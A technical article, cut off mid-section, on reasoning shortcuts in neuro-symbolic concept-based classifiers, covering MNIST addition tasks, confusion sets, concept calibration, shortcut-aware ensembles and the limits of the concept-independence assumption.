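# Miscalibrated concept predictions under reasoning shortcuts, and what uncertainty estimates reveal

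## Concept predictors, reasoning shortcuts and calibration

In some image classifiers, a neural network first recognises concepts in the image, such as pedestrians and red lights, and a set of rules then turns these into an answer. For example, a car might have to decide from a dashcam image whether to stop or go, under the rule that a pedestrian or a red light means stop. A model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still answers "stop" whenever it should, so checking only its answers would not reveal the mistake.

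Researchers call this failure a *reasoning shortcut*. Models that fall into one are usually highly confident in their wrong concept predictions. For example, a model might assign 99 percent probability to a red light that is not there. The error cannot be detected from the model's answers, but it might be detectable from some measure of the model's uncertainty.

A *concept* is a variable with a human meaning, such as "pedestrian present" or the value of a handwritten digit, that the model predicts before it predicts the answer. The *concept extractor* is the neural network that maps the input to probabilities over concepts. The *inference layer* derives the answer, or *label*, from the concepts. A model that joins a neural extractor to a rule-based inference layer is a *neuro-symbolic predictor*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues,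 describes an image for which the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. The rule is to stop if either is present. If the two concepts are independent given the image, as most such models assume, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets probability 0.92. Swapping the two concept probabilities gives the same result, so the label doesn't show which of the two was on the road.

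Concept annotations would show which concepts are correct, but they are expensive. BDD-OIA, the dataset of real driving scenes used in the example, has annotations for 21 concepts per frame. Most applications have none, so developers train on labels alone, and the extractor can learn any concepts that lead to the correct labels.

### Three ways of using the rules

DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language that incorporates neural networks, computes a label's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply it. A label that contradicts the rules gets probability zero. Training adjusts the concept extractor to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

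The Semantic Loss puts the rules into the training objective instead. The network outputs the concepts and the label in parallel, and training adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the total probability assigned to concept combinations that fit both the rules and the correct label. The rules apply only during training, so the label and the concepts are not guaranteed to agree on a new image.

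Logic Tensor Networks translate the rules into fuzzy logic, where each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If two concepts have degrees *a* and *b*, a common choice for the degree of "one or the other" is *a* + *b* − *ab*. Training pushes the extractor towards concepts that make the rules as true as possible given the correct label. At test time, the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rules.

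The choice among the three methods matters less for shortcuts than one might hope. They treat uncertain concepts differently, but once the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination of concepts, the rules admit the same label in each method. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed that a fully confident shortcut for one of these methods is therefore a shortcut for the others.

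### Definition and causes

In that 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that maximizes the likelihood of the training set but differs from the true concept distribution. In other words, the model learns a mapping that gives correct labels through concepts without their intended meaning. Because this mapping already maximizes the likelihood, neither further training nor more examples of the same kind would push the model away from it.

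In a toy case from the survey, a network learns to read images of digits from two training examples, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. If it reads the 2 as 4, the 3 as 1, the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, it gets both sums right and all four digits wrong. In an ordinary logic program, the programmer can rely on a symbol named "first digit" to mean that, but the name doesn't constrain a neural extractor, which is trained only on the labels, here the sums.

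The 2023 analysis traces shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor.

The rules are the main factor in whether a model can learn a reasoning shortcut. Suppose there are two yes-or-no concepts, coded 0 and 1. If the label is twice the first plus the second, each of the four combinations has its own label, so a model that gets every label right must also get every concept right. If the label is 1 whenever at least one concept is 1, three of the four combinations share a label, and the model can confuse them and still predict the label correctly. The driving rule also gives several combinations the same label.

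Training data can sometimes rule out shortcuts that the rules allow. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 to the toy case removes every shortcut. The model must now read the 5 as 5, which determines how it reads the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2. In the driving example, no amount of data removes every shortcut, because the model can still swap lights and pedestrians even when the training set contains every combination of them.

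The training objective determines which solutions are optimal. Training the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts penalises a model that reads both the 2 and the 5 as 4, because a decoder cannot redraw two different digits from one concept. But it does not penalise a shortcut that exchanges digits one for one. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, counted the fully confident solutions of a small task, predicting whether the number of ones among three bits is odd. There are 65,536 when training uses labels alone and 576 when it also uses reconstruction. Only one of those 576 is correct. *Concept supervision*, which adds examples with annotated concepts to the training, is more direct, but in the worst case it needs annotations for every combination of concepts.

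Architecture matters because it limits the mappings a network can learn. A network that sees two digit images at once can work out their sum and then output any pair of digits with that sum. To test how often this happens, Marconato and colleagues trained models on all pairs of digits until they had 30 per method with near-optimal likelihood. They found shortcuts in 96.7 percent of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9 percent of those with the Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. When they forced the network to process each digit separately, the share fell to zero for all three methods.

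The separation is less clean in real scenes. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog trained on labels alone reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, here out of 100) of 71.4 for the driving actions and 39.4 for the concepts. With concept supervision, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Shortcuts therefore don't explain all of the original shortfall. Some concepts are hard to recognise even with annotations, and the annotations for the concepts behind "turn left" were poor.

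### The digit tasks

Most controlled experiments use sums of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Four tasks recur in these experiments, where researchers know the true concepts and can choose how far the labels determine them.

| Task | Digit pairs in training | Label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | all pairs of digits 0 to 9 | the sum |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8, 1+5, 3+7, 1+9, 3+9 | the sum |
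| MNIST-Half | 0+0, 0+1, 2+3, 2+4 | the sum |
| Sum parity | pairs of digits 0 to 9 | whether the sum is odd or even |

MNIST-Add has no shortcuts if the same network reads each digit separately. The training set contains every digit paired with itself, so the value the network gives to a 7, for example, must equal 14 when doubled, and therefore must be 7. Without that restriction, the task has many shortcuts, as the 30-model experiment showed.

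MNIST-EvenOdd keeps the rule of addition but trains on only a few digit pairs. No training pair mixes an even digit with an odd one, and the only sums are 6, 10 and 12. A network can get every training sum right and every digit wrong by reading 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and vice versa. Trained models do reach solutions like this. In the 2023 experiments, where all the networks read the digits separately, unmodified models scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits. Papers list the task as having eight sums or sixteen pairs, depending on whether they count 0+6 and 6+0 separately.

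*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports that the task admits 49 shortcuts. However, solving the eight equations with values from 0 to 9 yields six readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, which makes 36 combinations, including the correct one. On either count, every digit can be misread without violating the equations.

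MNIST-Half has only the digits 0 to 4, and its labels determine how some of them must be read. The sum 0+0 = 0 fixes the zero, and 0+1 = 1 then fixes the one. For 2, 3 and 4 there are three solutions: the correct reading, the reading 3, 2, 3, and the reading 4, 1, 2. An image of a 2 could therefore be read as a 2, a 3 or a 4. The set {2, 3, 4} is its *confusion set*, the concept values consistent with the rules and training labels for a given input. (The main text of the BEARS paper names only the zero as safe. Its appendix gives zero and one, and the equations support the appendix.) The task is a good test of uncertainty estimates because uncertainty should be high for 2, 3 and 4 and low for 0 and 1.

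The rule is less restrictive when the label gives only the parity of the sum. A model trained on all pairs, with one network for both digits, still gets every label right if it reads each even digit as some even digit and each odd digit as some odd one. It also gets every label right if it reads every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even. Together, these allow 2 × 5¹⁰ mappings, more than 19 million, of which one is correct.

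### What wrong concepts cost

A reasoning shortcut does no harm if only the label matters and the data are like the training data. The survey states that label accuracy does not suffer and that methods that enforce the rules continue to do so. Shortcuts cause harm when someone relies on the concepts themselves.

One way to do that is to reuse them in a new task. Suppose an engineer puts the car's extractor into an autonomous ambulance and adds a rule allowing it to cross red lights in an emergency. The extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights, so in an emergency the ambulance drives on when there are people on the road. Further training can also build on the error. According to the survey, a model given a new task with stop signs may learn to classify these as red lights too.

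The shortcut also undermines readable explanations, which are a large part of the appeal of neuro-symbolic predictors. When a model with this shortcut stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will cite a red light. An engineer may also want a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians. Verification tools state this property in terms of the model's own concept "pedestrian", so if that concept does not track pedestrians, the proof can be valid even if the car does not always stop for them.

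### From avoiding shortcuts to noticing them

Papers on neuro-symbolic models showed signs of reasoning shortcuts from 2018 on, but researchers usually assumed that the rules would lead models to learn the intended concepts and that bad concepts were accidents of training. Early in 2023, a paper by Zenan Li and colleagues and another by Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, on learning a series of tasks, reported that such models reach high accuracy with unintended concepts. The second paper introduced the term "reasoning shortcuts". The formal definition and the four causes followed within the year.

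Remedies for reasoning shortcuts that need no annotations work only in some cases, and the reliable ones are expensive. In 2024 the BEARS paper proposed that a model that cannot avoid a shortcut should at least be *shortcut-aware*, meaning uncertain about the concepts that shortcuts affect and confident about the rest. It should achieve this without losing label accuracy or needing expensive annotations.

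Marconato and colleagues illustrate the idea with two faulty driving models. One classifies both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while the other classifies both as pedestrians. Both recognise green lights correctly. Averaging their predictions gives a pedestrian and a red light equal probability whenever either appears. The averaged model still outputs "stop" in these cases and remains confident about green lights. It can't tell pedestrians from red lights any better than either model alone, but its uncertainty now shows users which concepts it confuses. BEARS, the method the paper is named after, builds an ensemble of models on this principle.

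The survey, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, treats avoidance and awareness as separate strategies. It concludes that avoiding shortcuts without extensive annotation is still an open problem, which makes awareness important.

### Confidence, entropy and calibration

A model's *confidence* in a prediction is the probability it gives to the value it picks. *Entropy* takes in the whole distribution:

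H(p) = − Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the possible values c of the concept. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that puts 0.99 on "red light" and 0.01 on "no red light" has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and an even split has 1 bit. Equal probability on 2, 3 and 4 for an image of a 2 in MNIST-Half comes to about 1.58 bits. To see which digits a model is unsure about, Marconato and colleagues also compute the entropy of a yes-or-no question, such as whether the digit is a 3, and average it over the images.

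Entropy is attractive in practice because it needs no annotations, but it describes only the state of the model. It is low both when the model confidently predicts the correct concepts and when it confidently follows a shortcut, so entropy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Calibration* brings in the truth. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that of all the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent are correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

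ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Suppose a model reads 100 digits. For 80 of them its average confidence is 0.95, and it gets 40 right, so the gap is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. For the other 20 its average confidence is 0.60, and it gets 12 right, so the gap is zero. The concept ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.36. The same model then adds the digits in pairs, answers all 50 sums with an average confidence of 0.98, and gets 49 right, so its label ECE is zero. A shortcut can produce this pattern, so good calibration on labels is not evidence of good calibration on concepts, and the two ECEs should be reported separately.

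Computing ECE for concepts requires concept annotations, at least on a test set, and the shortcut could arise because such annotations were missing. A model can also have a low ECE without having learned anything. On balanced data, a model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth for every image is right about a tenth of the time, so its ECE is close to zero.

Many users also find probabilities hard to interpret, and more recent work replaces them with sets. A *prediction set* is a set of candidate values, such as {2, 3, 4}, that a model outputs instead of a single prediction. Its *coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the true value. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to concepts and labels together. This method uses annotated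 held-out examples to guarantee a chosen average coverage. Because the set of all ten digits always contains the right one, they also want the sets to be small. In addition, they want the concepts and labels in the sets to agree under the rules.

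## Theory: why training on labels alone gives confident wrong concepts

The rules and the training data explain why a model trained on labels alone learns wrong concepts, but not why it is so confident in them. The model could fit the labels just as well by spreading its probability over all the interpretations of the concepts that the rules and data allow.

### Maps from true to predicted concepts

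Let g be the true concepts behind an input and c the concepts that the model predicts. In the driving example, g might be "pedestrian, no red light" and c "no pedestrian, red light". The rules are a function β that turns concepts into a label. A fully confident extractor then amounts to a map α that sends each combination of true concepts to a combination of predicted ones. The map is *label-perfect* if

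β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g that occurs in training. The map that leaves every concept unchanged always meets this condition. Any other map that meets it is a reasoning shortcut.

This account assumes that each input determines its concepts, so a good enough network could identify them from the image. It also assumes that the rules are deterministic, so each combination of concepts has exactly one label. Sums of legible digits satisfy both assumptions. Dashcam images may violate the first, since a parked truck can hide a pedestrian. Even a perfect extractor should then be uncertain, whether or not there are shortcuts.

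Marconato and colleagues (2023) count the label-perfect maps for a network that sees the whole input at once. If n combinations of concepts share a label, the network can map each one to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that label. The total is the product over all labels. Under the driving rule with two concepts, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 label-perfect maps. For the parity of three bits, four combinations share each label, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. For MNIST-Add the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps, but only one remains if the same network reads each digit separately.

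### Why the likelihood does not favour any solution

Real extractors output probabilities, so they need not follow a single map. In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that any distribution of predicted concepts given the true ones is a mixture of maps:

p(c | g) = Σ_α ω_α · 1[c = α(g)],

where the weights ω_α are non-negative and sum to 1, and the bracket is 1 if α sends g to c and 0 otherwise. Under the two assumptions, if the model's labels are perfect, only label-perfect maps have positive weight.

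If a model gives any probability to a combination c that implies the wrong label, the correct label gets a probability below 1. A model that predicts labels perfectly therefore gives probability only to combinations that imply the right label. Drawing one combination for each g independently from p(c | g) produces a whole map from g to c, and this map must also give the right label for every g. Averaging these maps, weighted by their chance of being drawn, gives back the original distribution.

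The likelihood is the same for all of these mixtures. Put weight λ on one label-perfect map and 1 − λ on another. The probability of the correct label is

λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 1 = 1,

whatever the value of λ. Consider an image with a pedestrian and no red light. A model could put 99 percent on "red light only" and 1 percent on "pedestrian only", or split its probability evenly between them, or reverse the 99 and the 1. All three have the same training loss. As soon as there are two label-perfect maps, there are infinitely many optimal distributions.

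This result describes what the loss permits, but a given model may be more restricted. Most neuro-symbolic predictors treat the concepts as independent given the image, which rules out many mixtures. Logic Tensor Networks even penalise mixtures. For example, if the degrees of truth of "pedestrian" and "red light" are λ and 1 − λ, the fuzzy "or" gives 1 − λ(1 − λ), which is 0.75 for an even split and reaches 1 only when the model is certain of one or the other.

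The lemma also applies only to deterministic rules. Suppose that half of all drivers stop at a yellow light, so the best prediction for an image of a yellow light is 50 percent "stop". A model can make this prediction either by recognising the yellow light or by giving "red" and "green" half the probability each. Neither "red" nor "green" alone would give the best prediction, so the second solution is not a mixture of label-perfect maps.

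### Solving MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd

The digit tasks are small enough to solve by hand. Assume that one network reads both images, so α assigns a single value to each digit. In MNIST-Half, the sums fix α(0) and α(1), and α(2) determines the other two values, since α(3) = 5 − α(2) and α(4) = 6 − α(2). No value may exceed 4, so α(2) must be 2, 3 or 4. The digits (2, 3, 4) can therefore be read correctly, as (3, 2, 3), or as (4, 1, 2).

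The confusion set of a true combination g contains every value α(g) that some label-perfect map α gives it. In MNIST-Half, 2 and 4 have the same confusion set, and the confusion set of 3 is {1, 2, 3}.

Confusion sets depend on the model as well as on the rules. If the network could output any digit from 0 to 9, α(2) could take any value from 0 to 5, and there would be six solutions instead of three. If it took both images as input together, it could output any pair of digits with the right sum. The four training pairs would then have 1, 2, 4 and 3 possible readings, giving 24 maps that get every label right, and the network could even read the pair 0, 1 as 1, 0.

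In MNIST-EvenOdd, the even and the odd digits have separate equations. For the even digits they are

- α(0) + α(6) = 6
- α(2) + α(8) = 10
- α(4) + α(6) = 10
- α(4) + α(8) = 12

Suppose the network reads the 0 as k. The equations then force it to read 6 as 6 − k, 4 as 4 + k, 8 as 8 − k and 2 as 2 + k. Since 4 + k cannot exceed 9, k runs from 0 to 5. Similarly, among the odd digits, 1 and 3 go up by some k while 5, 7 and 9 go down by the same k, which is at most 5 because 5 − k cannot be negative.

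| Shift k | Reading of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Reading of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

The two shifts are independent, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 label-perfect maps. One is correct and the other 35 are shortcuts. Any nonzero shift makes every digit in its group wrong, so 25 of the shortcuts get all ten digits wrong and the other 10 get exactly five right.

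The published count of 49, from the appendix to the 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues, is wrong because it includes seven solutions in each group instead of six. They start from ten candidate values for α(8) and exclude 0, 1 and 3. But 3 is valid and belongs to the last row of the table, the exchange of even and odd digits for which the task is known. They also keep 2 and 9, which are impossible because α(8) = 2 would require α(4) = 10, and α(8) = 9 would require α(0) = −1. The conclusions of the BEARS paper do not depend on this count, but weighting all the solutions equally requires the correct list.

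### Which solution training reaches

If the loss is the same for confident and uncertain solutions, something else must make trained models confident. Overconfidence appears even where the independence assumption plays no part. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, trained networks to classify single MNIST digits from 0 to 5 using merged labels. The digit 0 has its own label, 1 and 2 share one, and 3, 4 and 5 share another. With only one concept per image, the network can represent any distribution over the digits, including an even spread over those that share a label. That even spread would have an average entropy of 0.94 nats on the digits 1 to 5, but the twenty trained networks averaged 0.05. They predicted 99.6 percent of the labels correctly, with an ECE of 0.588 on the digits that share a label.

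The gradient of the loss offers an explanation. A network of this kind computes a score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Let P be the total probability of the digits that fit the label. A gradient step on the log-likelihood raises the score of each fitting digit c in proportion to

p(c) · (1 − P) / P.

The digit that is already most probable gains the most. Suppose an untrained network is given an image of a 4 and assigns probability 0.20 to 3 and 0.15 each to 4 and 5. The score of 3 rises a third faster than the other two, although all three fit the label equally well. Its lead keeps growing until P is close to 1 and the gradient vanishes. Small random differences in the starting weights can therefore lead to confident predictions.

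These solutions need not be equally likely. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues trained ten Semantic Loss models and ten Logic Tensor Networks, which got nearly all the sums right and almost no digits. A model with one group of digits right would have scored at least 30 on the digits, so none of the twenty can have learned such a map. If training picked uniformly from the 36 maps, the chance that all twenty models would get every group wrong would be (25/36)²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Training evidently favours some of the completely wrong maps, but the scores do not show why.

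Training can fail to find the correct solution even when it is the only one left. A variant of the same experiment used concept annotations for the digits 4 and 9 only. Fixing these two digits sets both shifts to 0, which in principle removes every shortcut. Yet the digit score stayed at 0.1 for DeepProbLog and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks, and reached only 21.5 with the Semantic Loss. Adding a term to the objective that rewards using all digit values about equally often raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5, respectively. Counting solutions therefore shows only what a perfectly optimised model could learn.

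*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, August 2026) separates what the symmetries of the rules permit, what the architecture can realise and what optimisation selects. Xu trained models on MNIST arithmetic tasks, with ten random seeds per task, and found 94 cases where the answer was right but the digits were wrong. All were multiplications with a product of 0. A zero makes the other factor irrelevant, so a model that reads 0 × 3 as 0 × 7 still gives the right answer. For twelve other answers, a network shared between the two digits could also have confused concepts without changing the answer, but no model did.

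Xu then changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, and all the shortcuts moved to the new position. To see how much was due to chance, Xu simulated models that misread each digit independently, at the error rates of the trained ones. The simulated errors concentrated in the same place, at 6.2 per seed compared with 9.4 for the trained models, which had more in all ten seeds. The rule therefore determines where the shortcuts occur, and training makes them more frequent than independent errors would. However, these shortcuts are misreadings of individual images, so they do little to explain why a network adopts one row of the MNIST-EvenOdd table over another.

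### Maximum entropy as a target

Since the labels give no reason to prefer one label-perfect map, Marconato and colleagues propose not choosing among them. Of all the concept distributions with perfect labels, a model should have the one with the highest entropy:

maximise H(p(C | G)) over the label-perfect distributions.

The mixture lemma reduces this to choosing weights for the maps. For a given g, a mixture can put probability only on members of the confusion set. If the set has m members, the entropy is at most log m, with equality only when each member has probability 1/m. If the set has one member, the entropy is zero in every mixture. The target therefore requires uncertainty only about the concepts that shortcuts can change.

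In MNIST-Half, giving each of the three readings a weight of one third achieves this for all digits at once. The digits 2, 3 and 4 then each have 1.58 bits of entropy, while 0 and 1 have none. In MNIST-EvenOdd, equal weights on the 36 maps give every digit six equally likely values and 2.58 bits. Other tasks may not allow this. Suppose there are four label-perfect maps, the correct one and three that each misread a different symbol. For each of the three symbols to have a 50 percent chance of being misread, each faulty map would need a weight of one half. Those weights would sum to 1.5, but the total cannot exceed 1.

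Finding the label-perfect maps of a large task is hard, so BEARS approximates the target by training an ensemble whose members disagree about concepts. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf instead derive the uniform distribution from symmetry. They consider reversible relabellings of the concepts that leave the label unchanged. These relabellings form a group, and the values they can turn into one another form a confusion set. A prediction that stays the same under every such relabelling must give all values in a confusion set the same probability, so it must be uniform over that set.

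Their method, orbit-averaging, applies every relabelling s in the group S to the output of a single trained model and takes the average:

p̄(c | x) = (1/|S|) Σ_s p(s⁻¹(c) | x).

In the task with merged labels, the group contains the 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 ways of permuting digits that share a label. Orbit-averaging reduced the ECE on the confusable digits from 0.588 to 0.013 and left label accuracy at 99.6 percent. A five-member BEARS-type ensemble reached an ECE of 0.102. Orbit-averaging has an advantage in this comparison because it receives the correct group as an input, whereas the ensemble must learn the ambiguity through training.

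Orbit-averaging also requires reversible shortcuts, and many are not reversible. In MNIST-Half, one shortcut reads the digits 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, so 2 and 4 become indistinguishable. Another reads them as 4, 1 and 2, so 3 is confused with 1, which is still read as 1. The only reversible relabelling of the digits is the correct one, so averaging would leave an overconfident model unchanged. In MNIST-EvenOdd, only two of the 36 maps are reversible, the correct one and the full exchange of even and odd digits. Averaging would then spread the probability for a 0 over 0 and 5, and miss the other four values in its confusion set. One could instead permute whole pairs of digits with the same sum, but that would create doubt between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which the training data rule out for a network that reads the digits separately.

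The choice of symmetries can also create patterns that are not in the rules. In Xu's example from the CLE4EVR benchmark, two rendered objects must match in colour, shape and material. All 12 valid descriptions are equivalent if each attribute has its own relabellings, but 90.91 percent of the pairs of descriptions appear unrelated if one numbers the values of every attribute and permutes the numbers jointly. The order in which a configuration file lists the shapes then determines which ones count as interchangeable.

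### Is a uniform prediction calibrated?

Suppose that a model reaches the target on MNIST-Half and gives an image of a 2 probability one third each for 2, 3 and 4. The one third makes sense only as an average over possible worlds, since all images of a 2, not a third of them, are really 2s. In one world, the shapes we write as 2, 3 and 4 have those values. In another they stand for 3, 2 and 3, and in a third for 4, 1 and 2. The training images and their sums are identical in all three. If the worlds are equally likely, each of the model's candidates is right a third of the time.

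In the actual world, the same probabilities can be badly off in ways that no label would reveal. The model gives every image of a 3 a one-third chance of being a 1, though none of them are. It also gives each image of a 2, 3 or 4 a one-third chance of being a 2, but half of those images are 2s, because 2s are twice as common as either 3s or 4s in the four training pairs.

The low ECE of orbit-averaging is consistent with this. In that experiment, all digits with the same label receive the same uniform prediction and occur about equally often, so a one-third probability for each of 3, 4 and 5 matches their actual frequencies. If nine out of ten of those images showed a 3, the prediction would be the same but poorly calibrated.

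The probabilities that equal weights produce also depend on which concepts an engineer uses to describe the scene. Under the driving rule, if the network sees the whole image, the confusion set of a "stop" image has three members: pedestrian only, red light only, and both. A uniform distribution over these gives a pedestrian probability of 2/3. Adding "obstacle" as a third reason to stop gives seven combinations, four of them with a pedestrian, so the probability for the same image falls to 4/7. These probabilities are better read as a sign that the labels don't determine the concept than as an estimate of how often a pedestrian is present.

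That sign is still useful. If the rules are right and the two assumptions hold, the true value is always in the confusion set, because the correct map is always label-perfect. The set also shows which annotations would help. In MNIST-Half, annotating any one of 2, 3 or 4 determines the other two, while annotating 0 or 1 adds nothing.

But if a model happens to have learned the correct concepts, making it shortcut-aware leaves it just as uncertain as a model that learned a shortcut. In an emergency, a shortcut-aware version of the ambulance described earlier would assign some probability to a pedestrian being on the road and could stop. It would be equally uncertain at every red light with an empty crossing, so it would have to stop there too until someone supplied annotations that distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

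## Theory: what models that treat concepts as independent cannot express

A shortcut-aware model has to spread its probability over several label-perfect maps at once. Most neuro-symbolic predictors cannot do so, however long they train, because of the *independence assumption*. They compute the probability of a combination of concepts, given the input x, as a product:

p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) · … · p(c_k | x).

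Models treat concepts as independent to keep computation manageable. For the 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA, an independent model outputs 21 probabilities, while an unrestricted distribution has 2²¹, more than two million. To compute a label's probability, the model must also add up the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply it, which is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. With independent concepts, a system can compile the rules into a circuit of sums and products and reuse it for every image. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, list DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and four other systems that rely on the assumption, and add that fuzzy methods make it implicitly.

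The independence assumption restricts only a network's output. The network can process a whole street scene, but it must give a separate probability for each concept. Its predictions can still be correct when the image determines the concepts, because the right prediction is then certain about each one, and a product of separate probabilities can express that. The assumption becomes a problem when the model should be uncertain.

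### One sum with three readings

Take an image of a 2 and an image of a 3 from MNIST-Half, with the label 5. The three label-perfect maps read the pair as (2, 3), (3, 2) or (4, 1). A shortcut-aware model should therefore give the first digit equal probability of being 2, 3 or 4, and the second equal probability of being 1, 2 or 3. An independent model with these probabilities also has to allow every combination of them. Each of the nine sums below has probability 1/9:

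| | Second digit 1 | Second digit 2 | Second digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First digit 2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **First digit 3** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **First digit 4** | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Only three of the nine cells contain a 5, so the model gives the correct sum a probability of 1/3. That is still the most probable sum, but the training loss is log 3, or about 1.10, instead of zero. Further training will lower the loss by removing the model's uncertainty about the digits.

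A short calculation shows how little uncertainty can survive. If the model gives the first digit the distribution p₁ and the second p₂, the probability of a sum y is

P(y) = Σₐ p₁(a) · p₂(y − a) ≤ maxₐ p₁(a),

because the p₂ terms add up to at most 1. The same bound holds for the second digit. A model that gives the correct sum a probability of 0.98 must therefore be at least 98 percent confident in some value for each digit, right or wrong. Even modest doubt is expensive. If the model puts 0.9 on the reading (2, 3) digit by digit and 0.05 on each alternative value, the probability of a 5 falls to 0.815.

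A mixture of whole readings avoids the trade-off. It picks one of the three pairs with probability 1/3 and outputs both digits together, so the sum is always 5 and each digit still has 1.58 bits of entropy. The entropy of the pair is 1.58 bits as well, since the first digit determines the second, whereas the independent model in the table has 3.17 bits. The entropies of the single digits are the same in both models, so they cannot show whether a model's doubts fit together. (An ensemble of independent models that have learned different readings is a mixture of this kind.)

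### From a bias to a theorem

The 2024 paper made the argument without referring to particular shortcuts. Its example is a traffic light whose red and green lights must not be on together. An independent model satisfies this rule with probability 1 − p(red) · p(green), which equals 1 only if one of the two probabilities is zero. To always satisfy the rule, the model must therefore be certain that one particular light is off, although the rule gives no reason to choose one light over the other.

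Van Krieken and colleagues generalised this using *implicants*. An implicant is a choice of values for some of the concepts that guarantees that the rule holds, whatever values the others take. "Red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. They proved that an independent model satisfies a rule with certainty exactly when the concepts it predicts with certainty form an implicant. For the sum of two digits, every implicant fixes both digits, so the optimal predictions are isolated points, and a model can only move from one to another by passing through predictions with a higher loss.

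An independent model becomes more flexible once it is conditioned on the label. For example, conditioning the table above on the sum 5 leaves only the three correct cells, each with a third of the probability. The 2024 paper acknowledges this but points out that the training loss still depends on the probability of the label before conditioning. The model also can't be conditioned on the label at test time, when the label is unknown.

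A year later, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) connected the independence assumption to shortcuts in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, which examines when an independent model can be shortcut-aware. They assume, as the mixture lemma does, that images determine concepts and concepts determine labels. They also assume that all concepts are binary and that the network can output any probability for any concept. At a minimum, they require a shortcut-aware model to be able to represent some mixture that gives every map under consideration positive weight.

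According to their theorem, this is possible only if the confusion set of every true combination is exactly the set of combinations that some implicant allows. The table shows why. An independent model that gives nonzero probability to several values of each concept also gives nonzero probability to every combination of those values. These combinations form a complete grid, and all of them must imply the correct label.

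Most confusion sets are not complete grids. In a task that van Krieken and colleagues call XOR MNIST, a model is given two images, each a 0 or a 1, and must predict whether they differ. If the same network reads both images, the only shortcut swaps 0 and 1, so the confusion set of (0, 1) is {(0, 1), (1, 0)}. A grid that contains both pairs also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong label. Under the driving rule, the confusion set of a "stop" image is a complete grid except for "neither", which means "go".

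An exception is a task whose label repeats the first concept and ignores the second. The model can then express any degree of uncertainty about the second concept. The condition is stricter if the model must be able to represent every mixture of the maps, not just one. Each confusion set may then have only one member, or two that differ in a single concept.

The paper's experiment on XOR MNIST fits the theorem. All 20 independent models learned to predict the label, but 11 did so with the digits swapped. Average concept accuracy was 45.0 percent and average concept ECE was 55.0 percent, so the models were almost fully confident whether or not they had swapped the digits.

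### The case for independence

Before this theorem appeared, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) challenged the 2024 argument using its own example in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They represented each light by an MNIST image, a 1 for on and a 0 for off, and trained two separate networks on 3,200 pairs. The only label was whether the pair obeyed the rule that at most one light is on. Over 20 runs, the independent networks learned to recognise all four configurations almost perfectly.

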